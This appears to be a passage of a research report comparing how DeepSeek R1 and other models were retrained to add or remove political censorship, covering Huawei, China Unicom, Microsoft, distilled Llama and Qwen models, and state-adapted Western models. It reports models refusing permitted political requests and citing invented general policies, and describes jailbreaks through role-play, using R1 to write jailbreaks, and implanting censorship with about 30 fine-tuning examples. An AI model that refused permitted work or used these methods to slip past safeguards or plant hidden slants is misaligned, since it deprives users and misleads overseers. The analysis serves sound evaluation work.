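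Huawei says the model was "nearly 100% successful" against common harmful content, in tests that covered 14 types of threat (Jackson, 2025, *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Content Rules*). When the testers disguised their requests, for example through role-play, invented scenarios or coded text, success fell to about 40%. Huawei gives an overall score of 83%. If that is an average over ordinary and disguised requests, a little over 70% of the tests must have been ordinary ones, and a different mix could have given the same model a very different score.

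Huawei also says that DeepSeek-R1-Safe beat the original R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-235B by 8% to 15% in the same tests. If these are percentage points, R1 would already have scored between 68% and 75%, and the retraining would have changed less than the figure of nearly 100% suggests. Huawei reports that the retraining reduced performance by less than 1%. According to Jackson, this refers to tests of knowledge, mathematical reasoning and writing about counterfactual situations. A small average loss could still include a larger one in a particular language or subject, as R1 1776's did.

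### Political content and other harms

News reports presented the figure of nearly 100% as a measure of political censorship, but Huawei lists "politically sensitive content" alongside toxic speech and incitement to illegal activities, and has published no separate figure for politics. The original R1 already censored so many political questions that retraining could add little. The retraining may therefore have changed the model's answers about violence, fraud or insults more than its answers about Tiananmen.

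An earlier Chinese project does separate the types of harm. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes how the state-owned telecoms company China Unicom retrained R1 and six smaller models distilled from it. China Unicom named its version of the full model DeepSeek-R1-Safe, as Huawei did, but the two models are different. The researchers used about 50,000 examples of safety instructions and ordinary reasoning, and included the reasoning examples to protect the model's abilities.

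They tested the models in Chinese with CHiSafetyBench, which has multiple-choice questions about recognising risky content and open questions that a model should refuse. Its category "violation of values" includes inciting separatism, but also spreading violence and pornography, so it is only partly political. These are the changes for the full R1:

| Measure | Change after retraining |
|---|---|
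| Recognising risky content, all categories | +20.29 points |
| Recognising discrimination | +33.69 points |
| Recognising violations of values | +28.32 points |
| Recognising incitement to separatism | +72 points |
| Refusing risky questions, all categories | +13.39 points |
| Refusing questions about discrimination | +28.93 points |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | −1.8 points |

The 72-point jump implies that the original R1 answered at most 28% of the questions about separatism correctly, which is surprising because it insisted on China's claim to Taiwan whenever the subject came up. R1 may have refused these questions or recited a position instead of choosing an option, which the benchmark would have marked as wrong. If so, part of the improvement in "safety" came from getting the model to choose an option.

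The refusals show a different pattern from the multiple-choice scores. The percentages in the paper imply 197 open questions about discrimination and 266 about violated values. The retrained R1 refused about 62 more of these questions than the original did, and discrimination questions accounted for about 57 of that increase. Its refusals on values rose by only about two percentage points. One would expect this if DeepSeek had already trained R1 to refuse most of the political questions but had paid much less attention to discrimination.

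The averages that Zhang, Lei and colleagues report imply that the original R1 gave a harmful reply to fewer than 1% of the open questions. Most of the new refusals therefore replaced answers that did not count as harmful on the benchmark. The paper's text gives the average increase in refusals for all seven models as 18.39 points, but the rates in its table, 60.54% and 68.93%, are 8.39 points apart.

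Huawei used different examples and a further stage of training, so its results can't be inferred from China Unicom's. But China Unicom's results show why a single safety score is a poor measure of political censorship: a developer could raise the score a great deal while barely changing how the model handles Chinese politics.

### How the two retrainings compare

Microsoft and Huawei both changed R1's refusals at little apparent cost to its other abilities. Their published evidence overlaps less than one would like:

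| | MAI-DS-R1 | Huawei's DeepSeek-R1-Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | About 460,000 examples in many languages | Chinese and English examples, number not given |
| Method | Training on examples | Training on examples, then reinforcement learning |
| Political questions | Answers 99.3%, up from 30.7% | No separate figure |
| Ordinary harmful requests | Fulfils 20.9%, down from 44.1% | Blocks nearly 100%, with politics included |
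| Disguised requests | No test of jailbreaks | Blocks about 40% |
| Change in other abilities | Level with R1 on most tests | Loss of less than 1% |

All the figures for MAI-DS-R1 come from Microsoft, and all those for DeepSeek-R1-Safe come from Huawei and its partner. Outside studies support some related claims, such as that R1's safety training is weak and that R1 1776 tends to answer rather than refuse, but they don't confirm the results for either new model.

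Microsoft's training was clearly selective, since it moved the refusal rates for political and harmful requests in opposite directions. Huawei wanted the model to refuse more of both, so its results can't show whether the model distinguishes between the two kinds of request. They also don't show whether it still answers acceptable questions about Chinese politics, which the Chinese national standard tests separately.

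The robustness figures are the least comparable. Microsoft mostly tested plain requests and warns that clever prompts may still get harmful answers from its model. Huawei published a poor result on disguised requests, which makes its model look weaker than one whose developer reported no such test. Attackers may not need much skill, because *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* found that R1 can write jailbreaks that work on itself and on models from Google and Meta. Someone could therefore ask the original R1 to disguise a question for DeepSeek-R1-Safe.

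Disguising a request, for example as role-play, may also work differently for political questions than for dangerous ones. Many dangerous requests are for detailed instructions, so a role-play that produces only vague hints has failed. A political question can often be answered with just a date, a name or a frank description, so a partial answer can be enough. Huawei's 40% covers all types of request, so the rate for politics alone could be higher or lower.

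Both sets of weights are public, so outsiders could settle much of this by running the two models on Naseh and colleagues' prompts and on HarmBench. That would take some effort, because Huawei's instructions call for at least eight of its Atlas 800T A2 servers, and OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1* page shows that no provider has served Microsoft's model there since 12 December 2025.

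## Llama and Qwen models that learned censorship from DeepSeek's answers

Microsoft and Huawei changed R1's refusals on purpose, but other models picked up similar refusals while learning to reason, perhaps by accident. Along with R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models made by distillation, which here meant training existing models on R1's answers. Four started from Alibaba's Qwen (1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and two from Meta's Llama (8 and 70 billion). The Llama models are the better test of whether censorship can spread this way, because Meta had no reason to teach Llama the Chinese government's positions. Alibaba censors some of its own models, so a refusal in a distilled Qwen could have come from either Alibaba or DeepSeek.

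### The 800,000 training examples

Naseh and colleagues put the number of examples used for the distillation at about 800,000. That matches a set of 804,745 examples from R1's own post-training, which *DeepSeek-R1* breaks down by subject:

| Subject | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 49.1% |
| Programming | 211,129 | 26.2% |
| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 1.3% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 1.3% |
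| General | 177,812 | 22.1% |

Any political answers were probably in the general part, which covers writing, factual questions, translation and questions about the model itself. For this part, DeepSeek reused some of the examples it had used to fine-tune DeepSeek-V3. V3 does not normally write out its reasoning. DeepSeek had it do so for certain tasks, but not for simple messages such as "hello".

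If the reused examples included stock replies about Taiwan or Tiananmen without any reasoning, R1 would have learned from them both to repeat the official line and to skip reasoning. That would explain its behaviour, but DeepSeek has not published the examples, so this is a guess.

The six models may also have missed part of R1's political training. DeepSeek took the reasoning examples from an unfinished version of R1. It then trained R1 further with reinforcement learning that rewarded answers considered safe under the company's guidelines. The smaller models learned only from the examples, so if DeepSeek added some of the censorship in that last round, they would probably censor less than R1.

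### Llama before and after DeepSeek's training

In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager and colleagues ran their automated search for refused topics on Llama-3.3-70B and on the model DeepSeek made from it. The DeepSeek version refused all 12 groups of topics sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party. The search found no such refusals in the original Llama.

The two models started from the same weights, so DeepSeek's training is the obvious cause of the difference. A search can miss a topic that a model refuses only occasionally, but earlier versions of Llama also refused very few of Pan and Xu's fixed questions. DeepSeek's version also refused a few non-political subjects that Llama answered, including academic dishonesty and environmental destruction. DeepSeek's training therefore made the model somewhat more cautious in general, though the difference was much larger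 on Chinese politics.

The search can't show whether DeepSeek intended these refusals. DeepSeek may have wanted its smaller models to follow Chinese rules, or it may have reused a large set of examples without removing the political ones.

### Two measurements a hundred times apart

Other measurements of the distilled models disagree so badly that they hardly seem to describe the same software. Naseh and colleagues gave all six models the 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored and found almost no censorship. Cyberey and Evans tested three of the Qwen-based models on 1,455 sensitive prompts and found a great deal:

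| DeepSeek's version of | Censored, Naseh and colleagues | Refused, Cyberey and Evans | Skipped reasoning, Cyberey and Evans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.26% | 24.95% | 59.79% |
| Qwen 7B | 0.29% | 32.44% | 75.26% |
| Llama 8B | 0.25% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen 14B | 0.29% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen 32B | 0.30% | 43.57% | 74.78% |
| Llama 70B | 0.15% | Not tested | Not tested |

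In the first column, 0.15% is about 15 prompts and 0.30% about 30.

Different prompts explain some of the gap, but probably not much. Cyberey and Evans took their prompts from two public collections. One appears to be the collection that Naseh and colleagues rejected because so many of its prompts asked for something harmful. The makers of the other kept questions that an older Qwen model had refused, so some of the refusals may come from Alibaba's training.

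Cyberey and Evans also gave the three models 513 openly harmful prompts unrelated to Chinese politics. The models refused 7% to 26% of these but skipped their reasoning on only 2% to 5%, compared with 60% to 75% of the sensitive prompts. Harmful requests therefore cannot account for the skipped reasoning. Alibaba's training is also an unlikely source, because the Qwen2.5 models that DeepSeek started from don't write out their reasoning.

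The type of prompt Naseh and colleagues used probably doesn't explain why the 32B model censored so few. Most were long posts from Reddit and Twitter, which may be less likely than short questions to set off a stock reply, but about 1,030 of the 10,030 prompts were short questions written by GPT-4o. Even if all 30 prompts that the 32B model censored were among these, the rate for short questions would be only 3%. R1 had also censored all 10,030 prompts, which should have made censorship more likely in the models trained on its answers.

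The two studies also judged answers differently, but that doesn't explain the gap. Cyberey and Evans searched for typical refusal phrases, which misses answers that fluently repeat the official position. On 33% to 44% of the sensitive prompts, depending on the model, the reasoning was missing but the answer contained no refusal phrase. Many of these answers seemed to follow the Chinese government's views. Naseh and colleagues included such answers in their count, which should have made it higher.

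### One line break

The most likely explanation is the prompt format. Before a reasoning model answers, the software that runs it places a marker after the user's question to open the reasoning. In the distilled models, a single line break after this marker leads to normal reasoning, while a double line break leads straight to the closing marker, leaving the reasoning empty. Cyberey and Evans ended their prompts at the opening marker, so the model could generate either.

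In its *DeepSeek-R1* usage notes, DeepSeek warns that R1-series models tend to skip their reasoning on "certain queries", which it doesn't specify. To prevent this, it recommends starting every response with the opening reasoning marker and a single line break, which pushes the model into reasoning before it has generated any text. Naseh and colleagues used a stronger form of this technique on R1 itself, writing the first words of its reasoning.

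Naseh and colleagues don't state which format they used for the distilled models. They set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to 0.6 "as recommended by the model developers", who give that recommendation in the same list as the advice about the line break. Their results also look like those of models that had to reason. In most of the few censored replies, the model wrote some reasoning and then refused or recited, as R1 usually did when the trick failed. For example, when asked how questions about Tiananmen Square affected "virtual citizen credits", one distilled model introduced itself as DeepSeek-R1 in its reasoning and then refused to answer.

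Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, although doing so would take little effort. Researchers could run the same prompts through the 7B model with and without the line break, and have the same judge assess both sets of answers. If the censorship rate rose from well under 1% to about 30% or more, that would resolve the conflict.

So far, the evidence that the distilled models censor is stronger than the evidence that they don't. Rager and colleagues found that the 70B Llama often refused without reasoning, and Perplexity also found heavy censorship in that model with its China test. The only figure for the 8B Llama comes from Naseh and colleagues, so it remains unclear how much that model censors when nothing prompts it to reason.

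If the line break is responsible, each team's figures are correct for the way it ran the models. A company that follows DeepSeek's advice might never notice censorship that another company, using the same weights without following it, would see every day.

### Thirty answers about Taiwan

DeepSeek's training examples are not public, so nobody outside the company can count the political ones. Naseh and colleagues instead measured how many censored answers it takes to make a model censor. They started with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, and 1,000 examples that other researchers had published for teaching models to reason. They added up to 30 prompts about Taiwan, each paired with R1's template answer and empty reasoning, and fine-tuned the model on the combined set for five passes. GPT-4.1 then judged the model's answers to 200 other Taiwan prompts that R1 had censored.

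The more censored answers the training data contained, the more the model censored. With 30, which is less than 3% of the data, it censored 191 of the 200 test prompts, or 95.5%. The researchers also compared three ways of choosing just ten examples:

| The ten added examples | Test prompts censored |
|---|---|
| Template answers chosen at random | 82.0% (164 of 200) |
| Template answers covering ten different subtopics | 84.5% (169 of 200) |
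| One fixed refusal as the answer to every prompt | 98.5% (197 of 200) |

The first two results differ by only five prompts, which could easily be chance, so covering more subtopics may not have helped. The fixed refusal clearly worked better. Naseh and colleagues suggest that a model memorises one repeated sentence more easily than ten different replies. GPT-4.1, the judge, may also detect censorship more reliably in an apology than in a slanted answer, which would explain part of the difference.

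The added examples did little visible damage to the model's abilities:

| Version | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 16.7% | 33.8% | 77.0% |
| Trained with no censored examples | 16.7% | 41.9% | 84.6% |
| Trained with 30 censored examples | 20.0% | 43.4% | 81.2% |

The apparent gain on AIME is one more correct answer out of 30, and the drop on MATH-500 is 17 fewer out of 500. The version without censored examples probably scored slightly high on MATH-500 by chance. All six versions with censored examples scored lower, at 80.0% to 82.8%, which might reflect a small real decline. But even the version with a single censored example scored only 81.0%, and one answer about Taiwan can hardly have harmed the model's mathematics.

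### Side effects on other subjects

The censorship spread beyond Taiwan. Naseh and colleagues also tested 200 prompts from ten other politically sensitive categories, and the model censored more of these as they added training examples, though less than it did on Taiwan. The other 1,000 training examples were reasoning problems and probably included few political questions, if any, so the model had little from which to learn where the restriction ended. Adding some normal answers about Tibet or Hong Kong might have kept the censorship narrower, but the researchers didn't try this.

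The more censored answers the model had trained on, the more often it also answered biology, chemistry and physics questions without writing any reasoning. It had evidently learned to skip the reasoning partly independently of the subject of Taiwan. The answers were not necessarily wrong, and the GPQA score did not fall. Still, a developer might notice missing reasoning on a chemistry problem long before anyone asked the model about Taiwan.

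R1 had censored all 200 Taiwan test prompts, so the experiment does not show how the model would answer harmless questions about Taiwan, such as what to see in Taipei. A model that recited the official position whenever the word "Taiwan" appeared would have scored the same as one that recited it only when asked about sovereignty.

More importantly, the model is small and Chinese. Alibaba's post-training changed how Qwen2.5 handles sensitive questions about China, so the 30 answers may have strengthened an existing tendency. A large Western model might need many more. DeepSeek's 70B Llama, which is such a model, learned the censorship from a set of 800,000 examples, but it is unclear how many of those it needed. A few dozen might have been enough if the absolute number matters, but if the share of the data matters, 3% of DeepSeek's set would be more than 23,000 examples.

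A useful further experiment would be to repeat the training with Llama-3.1-8B, which is about the same size as the Qwen model. Another would be to teach Qwen to avoid a subject unrelated to China, such as Catalan independence. If 30 examples worked equally well for that subject, Alibaba's earlier training would matter much less.

### Training Western models to take a political side

Researchers have also trained small Western models to take sides in politics. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) describes fine-tuning identical models on examples of conservative and liberal American positions, and cites three earlier projects that gave Llama, Mistral and ChatGPT models particular ideologies.

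*Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse* (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on comments and replies from Reddit. The researchers compared the original and fine-tuned models, each with and without detailed instructions. This comparison is useful because a chat model will often argue for a party when asked, so training matters only to the extent that it does more than asking does.

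Such training costs very little. The researchers behind *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned their models on a single Nvidia graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, in two passes over the data. They stored the original weights in 4 bits each, which shrinks a model with 7 billion parameters to about 3.5 gigabytes, and they left those weights unchanged. Instead they trained a small correction to each table of weights, using a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA:

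new table = original table + (A × B)

A and B are long, thin tables. If the original table is 4,096 × 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With the width of 16 that these researchers used, A is 4,096 × 16 and B is 16 × 4,096, so together they hold 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the original. Training changes only A and B, so anyone who can rent one modest graphics card for a while can do it.

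These three projects show that political fine-tuning of small Western models is cheap and practical. But they taught models to argue for a position, not to avoid a subject or recite a government's line, so they don't show that 30 examples would make Llama censor questions about Taiwan.

It can be hard to tell whether such training has worked. According to *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, people tend to see a biased answer as more objective when it agrees with their own politics, so a developer whose staff share a model's new slant might miss it.

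### Slant from Chinese state media

Waight and colleagues' experiment, which trained Llama 2 on Chinese state-scripted news, comes closest to teaching a Western model a state's positions. They compared pairs of answers, so the rate for an unchanged model would be about 50%. After training on 6,400 articles, it was almost 80%.

A companion page, *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, adds that general Chinese web text also made the answers more favourable to the government, though by less. Part of the effect may therefore come from reading more Chinese text in general, although that web text also contains copies of state news. The slant also spread to questions in other languages, especially those with similar scripts, such as Japanese. The most striking answer, in which the model called China a democratic country, came after much heavier training,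 on 64,000 articles according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses*.

The contrast with Naseh and colleagues' 30 examples is large, although the two experiments used different models and measured different things. One would expect this contrast, because a fine-tuning example shows a model how to answer a question, while a news article may change what the model tends to write about China without showing it how to answer.

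Commercial models have learned from the same kind of news. In tests from 2023 and 2024, Waight and colleagues gave several of them the first half of distinctive phrases from Chinese state media. The models completed the phrases correctly 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed ordinary web text. Messing, a member of the team, found in a 2026 follow-up, *state media llm*, that newer models complete such phrases substantially more often.

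Nine people compared commercial models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of cases. Across 37 countries, models also described governments more favourably in the languages of places with less press freedom.

*Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) tested models with questions about US-China tensions in English and Mandarin, framing each issue both ways so that a tendency to agree would cancel out. All 11 models, including the American ones, leaned further towards China in Mandarin. The paper rightly calls this an association rather than a proven cause, since a model might also adjust its answers to suit a presumed Chinese reader, whatever the source of its training data.

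Languages with little text online may be especially exposed to state media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) matched 118 million state media articles against the kind of web data used to train models. It found that state media made up as much as 17.8% of the Uyghur text, so developers would have trouble keeping it out of a model's Uyghur training data.

So far, this exposure seems to produce slanted answers rather than refusals. The non-Chinese models in Pan and Xu's study rarely refused, while the Llama model that DeepSeek trained on its own examples refused to answer questions on whole groups of topics.

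Chinese models' answers could still reach Western models through the web. People have presumably posted many of R1's answers online since January 2025, including template answers, and a developer who collects web pages for pretraining may unknowingly pick these up. *DeepSeek-R1* describes this happening in the other direction with V3, since some of the web pages used to pretrain it contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not include those answers on purpose.

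## Western models adapted to state content rules

Apple and OpenAI have worked on versions of their products that follow another government's rules on speech, and Saudi Arabia's AI authority has retrained a Western open-weight model. The public record is clearest about China's legal demands on Apple. One person who worked on OpenAI's project for the United Arab Emirates said it had a political aim. Only the Saudi developers have published an account of how they changed a model's weights, and they say their purpose was linguistic and cultural.

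Judging how these changes affected a model's values requires knowing where they were made. A filter can block an answer that the model underneath would still write, so it shows that a government can control the service but not whether the model has changed. A system prompt can include an instruction to avoid a subject, but whoever controls the prompt can delete that instruction. Further training changes the weights, so it may also change the model's dispositions.

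### How registration favours Chinese models

China's Interim Measures apply to both Chinese and foreign companies that offer generative AI to the public on the mainland. According to The Next Web's *Apple trained its own AI model for China*, companies must register every generative model they offer to the public there. A company that wants to use a Western model therefore needs the regulator's approval.

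Using a Chinese model is much easier. In November 2024 a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, told the Financial Times that foreign device makers would find approval "simple and straightforward" if they used a Chinese company's approved model. Those without a local partner faced a "difficult and long process", according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Faces Complex Approval Process in China* (2024). Anyone in China can run downloaded Llama weights privately, but a company that put them in a public chatbot would presumably have to take the model through the security assessment itself, which the developer of an approved Chinese model has already done.

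Mercedes-Benz's in-car assistant was the first product of its kind from a foreign company to win approval in Beijing, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025). Its generative abilities come from Skylark, a model from the Chinese company Douyin, so Mercedes-Benz did not have to adapt a Western model to Chinese rules.

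A Chinese company that built a public chatbot on Llama would have to go through the same registration process, but one that only published modified Llama weights, as DeepSeek has done, probably would not.

The official described a strong incentive to use Chinese models, but not a ban on foreign ones. Apple may be the first foreign company to get its own model approved.

### Apple Intelligence in mainland China

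Apple Intelligence is a set of AI features on Apple devices, including tools that rewrite text and summarise notifications. Outside China, Apple combines its own models with ChatGPT, which is not available in mainland China.

According to the first detailed reports, from February 2025, Alibaba was building on-device software that would check the output of Apple's models and modify it to meet the Chinese government's requirements before users saw it. Users would not know when the software had intervened, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Plan for China Detailed in New Report* (2025). AppleInsider adds that Apple Intelligence would switch off whenever an update was available, so that nobody could use it with outdated censorship rules.

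When an event suddenly becomes sensitive, a company can add it to a filter's list of blocked subjects far sooner than it can retrain and test a model. Under the reported plan, Apple could also have kept the same weights it used in other countries.

Apple later seems to have gone further. Three unnamed people told Reuters in August 2026 that Apple had trained a language model specifically for China, with Alibaba's support. The report, published in The Standard as *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba's support*, gives no technical details. It doesn't specify whether Apple retrained one of its existing models or trained a new one from scratch, or what the model learned about politics. Apple and Alibaba did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

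If Apple retrained an existing model, it may have changed dispositions it had trained in earlier. If it trained the model from scratch, an American company would have built it under Chinese rules, with no earlier values to overwrite.

The finished product also relies on a Chinese model. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Cleared to Launch in China* (2026) reported that the regulator registered Apple's service in July 2026 and that Alibaba confirmed its Qwen model would power some functions, including text and image generation. In October, *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China* (Tate, 2026) reported that Alibaba's models had been cleared. Developers could test the features from 4 November, according to TechNode's *Apple Intelligence enters developer beta in China with Qwen integration* (2026), and Apple planned a general release in December.

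China Daily's *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (2026) reports that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, can pass some questions to Qwen after asking the user for permission. Users can also ask Qwen to write new text or explain what the camera sees. The first release also includes translation, suggested replies, and tools for summarising and correcting text.

An iPhone user in Shanghai who asked Siri about the Tiananmen protests would therefore probably get Qwen's answer. For questions like this, Apple seems to have met the Chinese rules by using a model that already follows them, much as Mercedes-Benz did, so researchers could learn little about Apple's own model from the answer.

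Summaries might be more revealing, if Apple's own model writes them. Testers could send the same news alerts about a protest to a Chinese and an American iPhone and compare the summaries. Matching summaries would not rule out censorship, since R1 summarised articles on subjects it refused to discuss. If the Chinese iPhone left out the political part, testers couldn't tell whether the model had omitted it or Alibaba's software had removed it. It is also unclear whether the filter reported in 2025 is part of the product Apple is releasing.

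### A ChatGPT for the Emirati government

In February 2026 OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, on a version of ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates. G42's chairman is the country's national security adviser and a brother of its president. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the version would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. A person who worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

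OpenAI officials confirmed to Albergotti's outlet, Semafor, that they were designing a fine-tuned version for the government. Only that one unnamed source described the hope for a political line, which may differ from what OpenAI agreed to or delivered.

OpenAI would also keep offering its global ChatGPT in the UAE, restricting its answers where Emirati law prohibits certain content. Nothing in the report suggests that any law requires the government's own chatbot to reflect the monarchy's outlook, so that would be a customer's request, which OpenAI could refuse.

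On the day Semafor published its story, OpenAI set out limits on such work in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026). Adapting ChatGPT to a country may affect its language or tone, but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires OpenAI to leave something out, ChatGPT must tell the user what type of information is missing and why. It must also identify anything added. By contrast, the filter that Alibaba was reportedly building for Apple would have worked without the user's knowledge.

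A chatbot that followed these rules could hardly misstate facts to promote the monarchy's views. But OpenAI lists the rules as commitments for products it offers directly to consumers, which might not include a version for government use. For every deployment, OpenAI says it will not allow its models to enable persecution or mass surveillance, or to be used for manipulation or for eroding participation in civic life. A chatbot that favours the government's position might count as manipulation, depending on how the term is interpreted.

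Of these cases, the UAE version of ChatGPT is the most likely to involve changing a leading commercial model's weights for political reasons. Albergotti writes that OpenAI adapts ChatGPT to local markets by adding "new layers" through post-training, without retraining the model. This probably means only that OpenAI does not repeat pretraining, since post-training also changes a model's weights or adds to them. OpenAI could also impose some of the restrictions with a system prompt or a filter, and it has not published which method it uses for which restrictions.

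A model can be adapted to a country without political changes. OpenAI, for example, has been testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates the local curriculum and teaching methods. Teaching a model Emirati Arabic is likewise not political in itself, but the same round of training could add a political line, and an outsider would have trouble telling the two changes apart.

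By November 2026 OpenAI's business in the UAE had grown considerably, but it is unclear whether the specialised chatbot was finished. OpenAI signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi on 2 November, according to *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026). One covers a system, already in use for food imports, that helps officials check permit applications against government rules. Another is a five-year agreement with a G42 subsidiary to bring OpenAI's models to the country's government, businesses and schools. A model that checks food permits has to apply Emirati regulations, but it doesn't have to discuss the monarchy any differently.

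### How Saudi Arabia retrained Llama 2

The Saudi Data and AI Authority, a government body, created ALLaM to work well in both Arabic and English. *ALLaM* (Bari, Alnumay and colleagues, 2024) describes three models that started from Llama 2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and a fourth, with 7 billion, that the developers trained from scratch. The survey *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that only some ALLaM models began as Llama 2.

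Llama 2's tokenizer often split Arabic words into single letters, which made training slow and expensive. The developers added tokens for common Arabic letter sequences. They set each new token's initial embedding to the average of Llama 2's embeddings for the fragments it replaced.

They then continued pretraining the 7B and 13B models on 1.2 trillion tokens, in addition to the 2 trillion that Meta had used, so more than a third of those models' pretraining took place in Saudi Arabia. They trained the 70B model on up to 600 billion additional tokens. The text was 55% English and 45% Arabic, and the developers had machine-translated half of the Arabic from English.

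This improved the models in both languages. These are the scores of the finished chat models on two versions of MMLU, the test of general knowledge:

| Model | Arabic MMLU | English MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 35.8 | 53.3 |
| ALLaM 13B | 68.1 | 61.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 40.8 | 61.2 |
| ALLaM 70B | 75.9 | 75.4 |

Most of this is plainly adaptation to a language, but some of it could also have unintentionally introduced political slant. News made up 14% of the original Arabic text, or about 38 billion tokens in the full run. The paper doesn't name the news outlets, and the developers had no date for sharing the data. If much of the news came from state-controlled media, it might have influenced the models as Waight and colleagues observed when they trained Llama 2 13b, the model ALLaM 13B started from, on Chinese state-scripted articles. But news was only about 3% of the whole mixture,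 whereas Waight and colleagues trained on little else.

Post-training gave the developers more direct control over sensitive answers. They first fine-tuned the models on about six million Arabic and English examples. For the Arabic examples, they drew on local institutes that specialise in subjects such as history and politics. The examples also covered religion.

The next stage was direct preference optimization, or DPO. Each training example contains a prompt and two answers, one preferred and one rejected, and training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. A penalty keeps the model from moving too far from its previous behaviour. Bari and colleagues collected 25,854 examples and expanded them to about 245,000 by generating more rejected answers. The prompts covered religion, Middle Eastern culture, illegal activities and human rights, among other subjects.

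People checked and edited every preferred answer. The rejected answers came from the model in training or a similar one, and the developers did not verify that those answers were worse. On a question about human rights, the training therefore moved the model away from what it would otherwise have said and towards a reply that people working for a government authority had approved.

This training by a state body is a documented change to a Western model's weights, and it covered some politically sensitive subjects, but its political direction is unknown. The approved answers on human rights might defend the Saudi government's conduct, describe international criticism of it fairly, or do some of each. The paper's account of this training mentions no law or political position that the answers had to follow.

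Even a few political examples might have had an effect. In early experiments with small datasets, the developers noticed problems when only 0.1% of the preference data was faulty. Naseh and colleagues needed just 30 template answers to make a small Qwen model censor questions about Taiwan.

The evaluations would have missed most changes of this kind. Human judges compared ALLaM's answers with other models' on ten questions in each of seven subjects, including politics. They looked for coherent, grammatical and reasonable answers without hate speech or bias, so a fluent answer that left out the government's critics could have won.

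### Humain Chat

The Saudi company Humain launched a public chatbot, Humain Chat, in August 2025, first in Saudi Arabia, as The New Arab's *Halal-GPT* (2025) reported. It runs on a newer model, ALLaM 34B, which HUMAIN's *Powering the Next Generation of AI* presents as "grounded in our values, history & heritage". Earlier ALLaM models were modified Llamas, but none of the Llama-based models that Bari and colleagues describe has 34 billion parameters, so Humain Chat is not necessarily a modified Llama.

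More than 600 subject experts and 250 evaluators helped refine the model to suit Islamic values and Middle Eastern culture, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN Chat goes live powered by ALLaM 34B LLM*. Humain runs the service entirely inside Saudi Arabia, in line with the country's law on personal data. That law concerns privacy and doesn't require any particular political answers.

There is little evidence of political restrictions. Tech.az's *Saudi Arabia's AI company unveils halal chatbot* relays Bloomberg's comment that the chatbot may limit information to comply with Saudi government rules. The comment seems to be a reasonable worry about a chatbot that began as a government project, rather than a test result.

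*UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B* (Nacar, 2025) tested Humain Chat, mainly on language and general ability. Nacar entered 23 prompts five times each, and three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored the 115 answers. The chatbot averaged 4.54 out of 5 on safety. One safety prompt was a question about who was the first person to have lived in the future, to which the correct response was "I don't know". Others were attempts to get the chatbot to ignore its instructions. Politics was not one of the seven categories, so the safety score doesn't show how the chatbot discusses the Saudi government.

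Nacar had to use the website because Humain offered no weights or API, and this limits what any test of the chatbot can show. When Nacar asked in a Saudi dialect about that day's weather in Riyadh, the chatbot often replied in English with the current conditions and temperature. It could not have learned these in training, so the service had probably looked them up. Other software could also contribute to answers about the royal family, so a refusal on the website might come from the weights, a system prompt or a filter.

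### Refusals without a government order

A Western model may also refuse to criticise some governments more often than others, even if nobody has adapted it to their rules. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders around the world. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about countries with permissive speech laws and 34% of requests about countries with restrictive ones.

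The board sent its requests from Australia, and the models ran mainly on computers in the United States, so the restrictive countries' laws gave the companies no obvious reason to refuse. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer against the King of Thailand because the flyer would break the Thai law against insulting the monarchy. Other models attributed their refusals to a general policy against criticising named leaders, but then wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles III.

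The board could not determine the cause. The models may have learned the restrictions from their training data, the developers may have imposed them deliberately, or the developers may have trained the models to avoid requests that could put someone in danger. The last explanation has some support, because models that advised against protesting a restrictive government often mentioned the legal and physical risks to the protester and seldom praised the government. One of the five companies is Chinese, so the average doesn't describe Western models alone.

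These results make the Emirati case harder to judge. If OpenAI's version for the UAE refused to write a poem mocking the president, the ordinary ChatGPT might refuse too. Researchers would have to give both versions the same prompts and compare the answers to see what the adaptation had changed.

### Measuring a change in the weights

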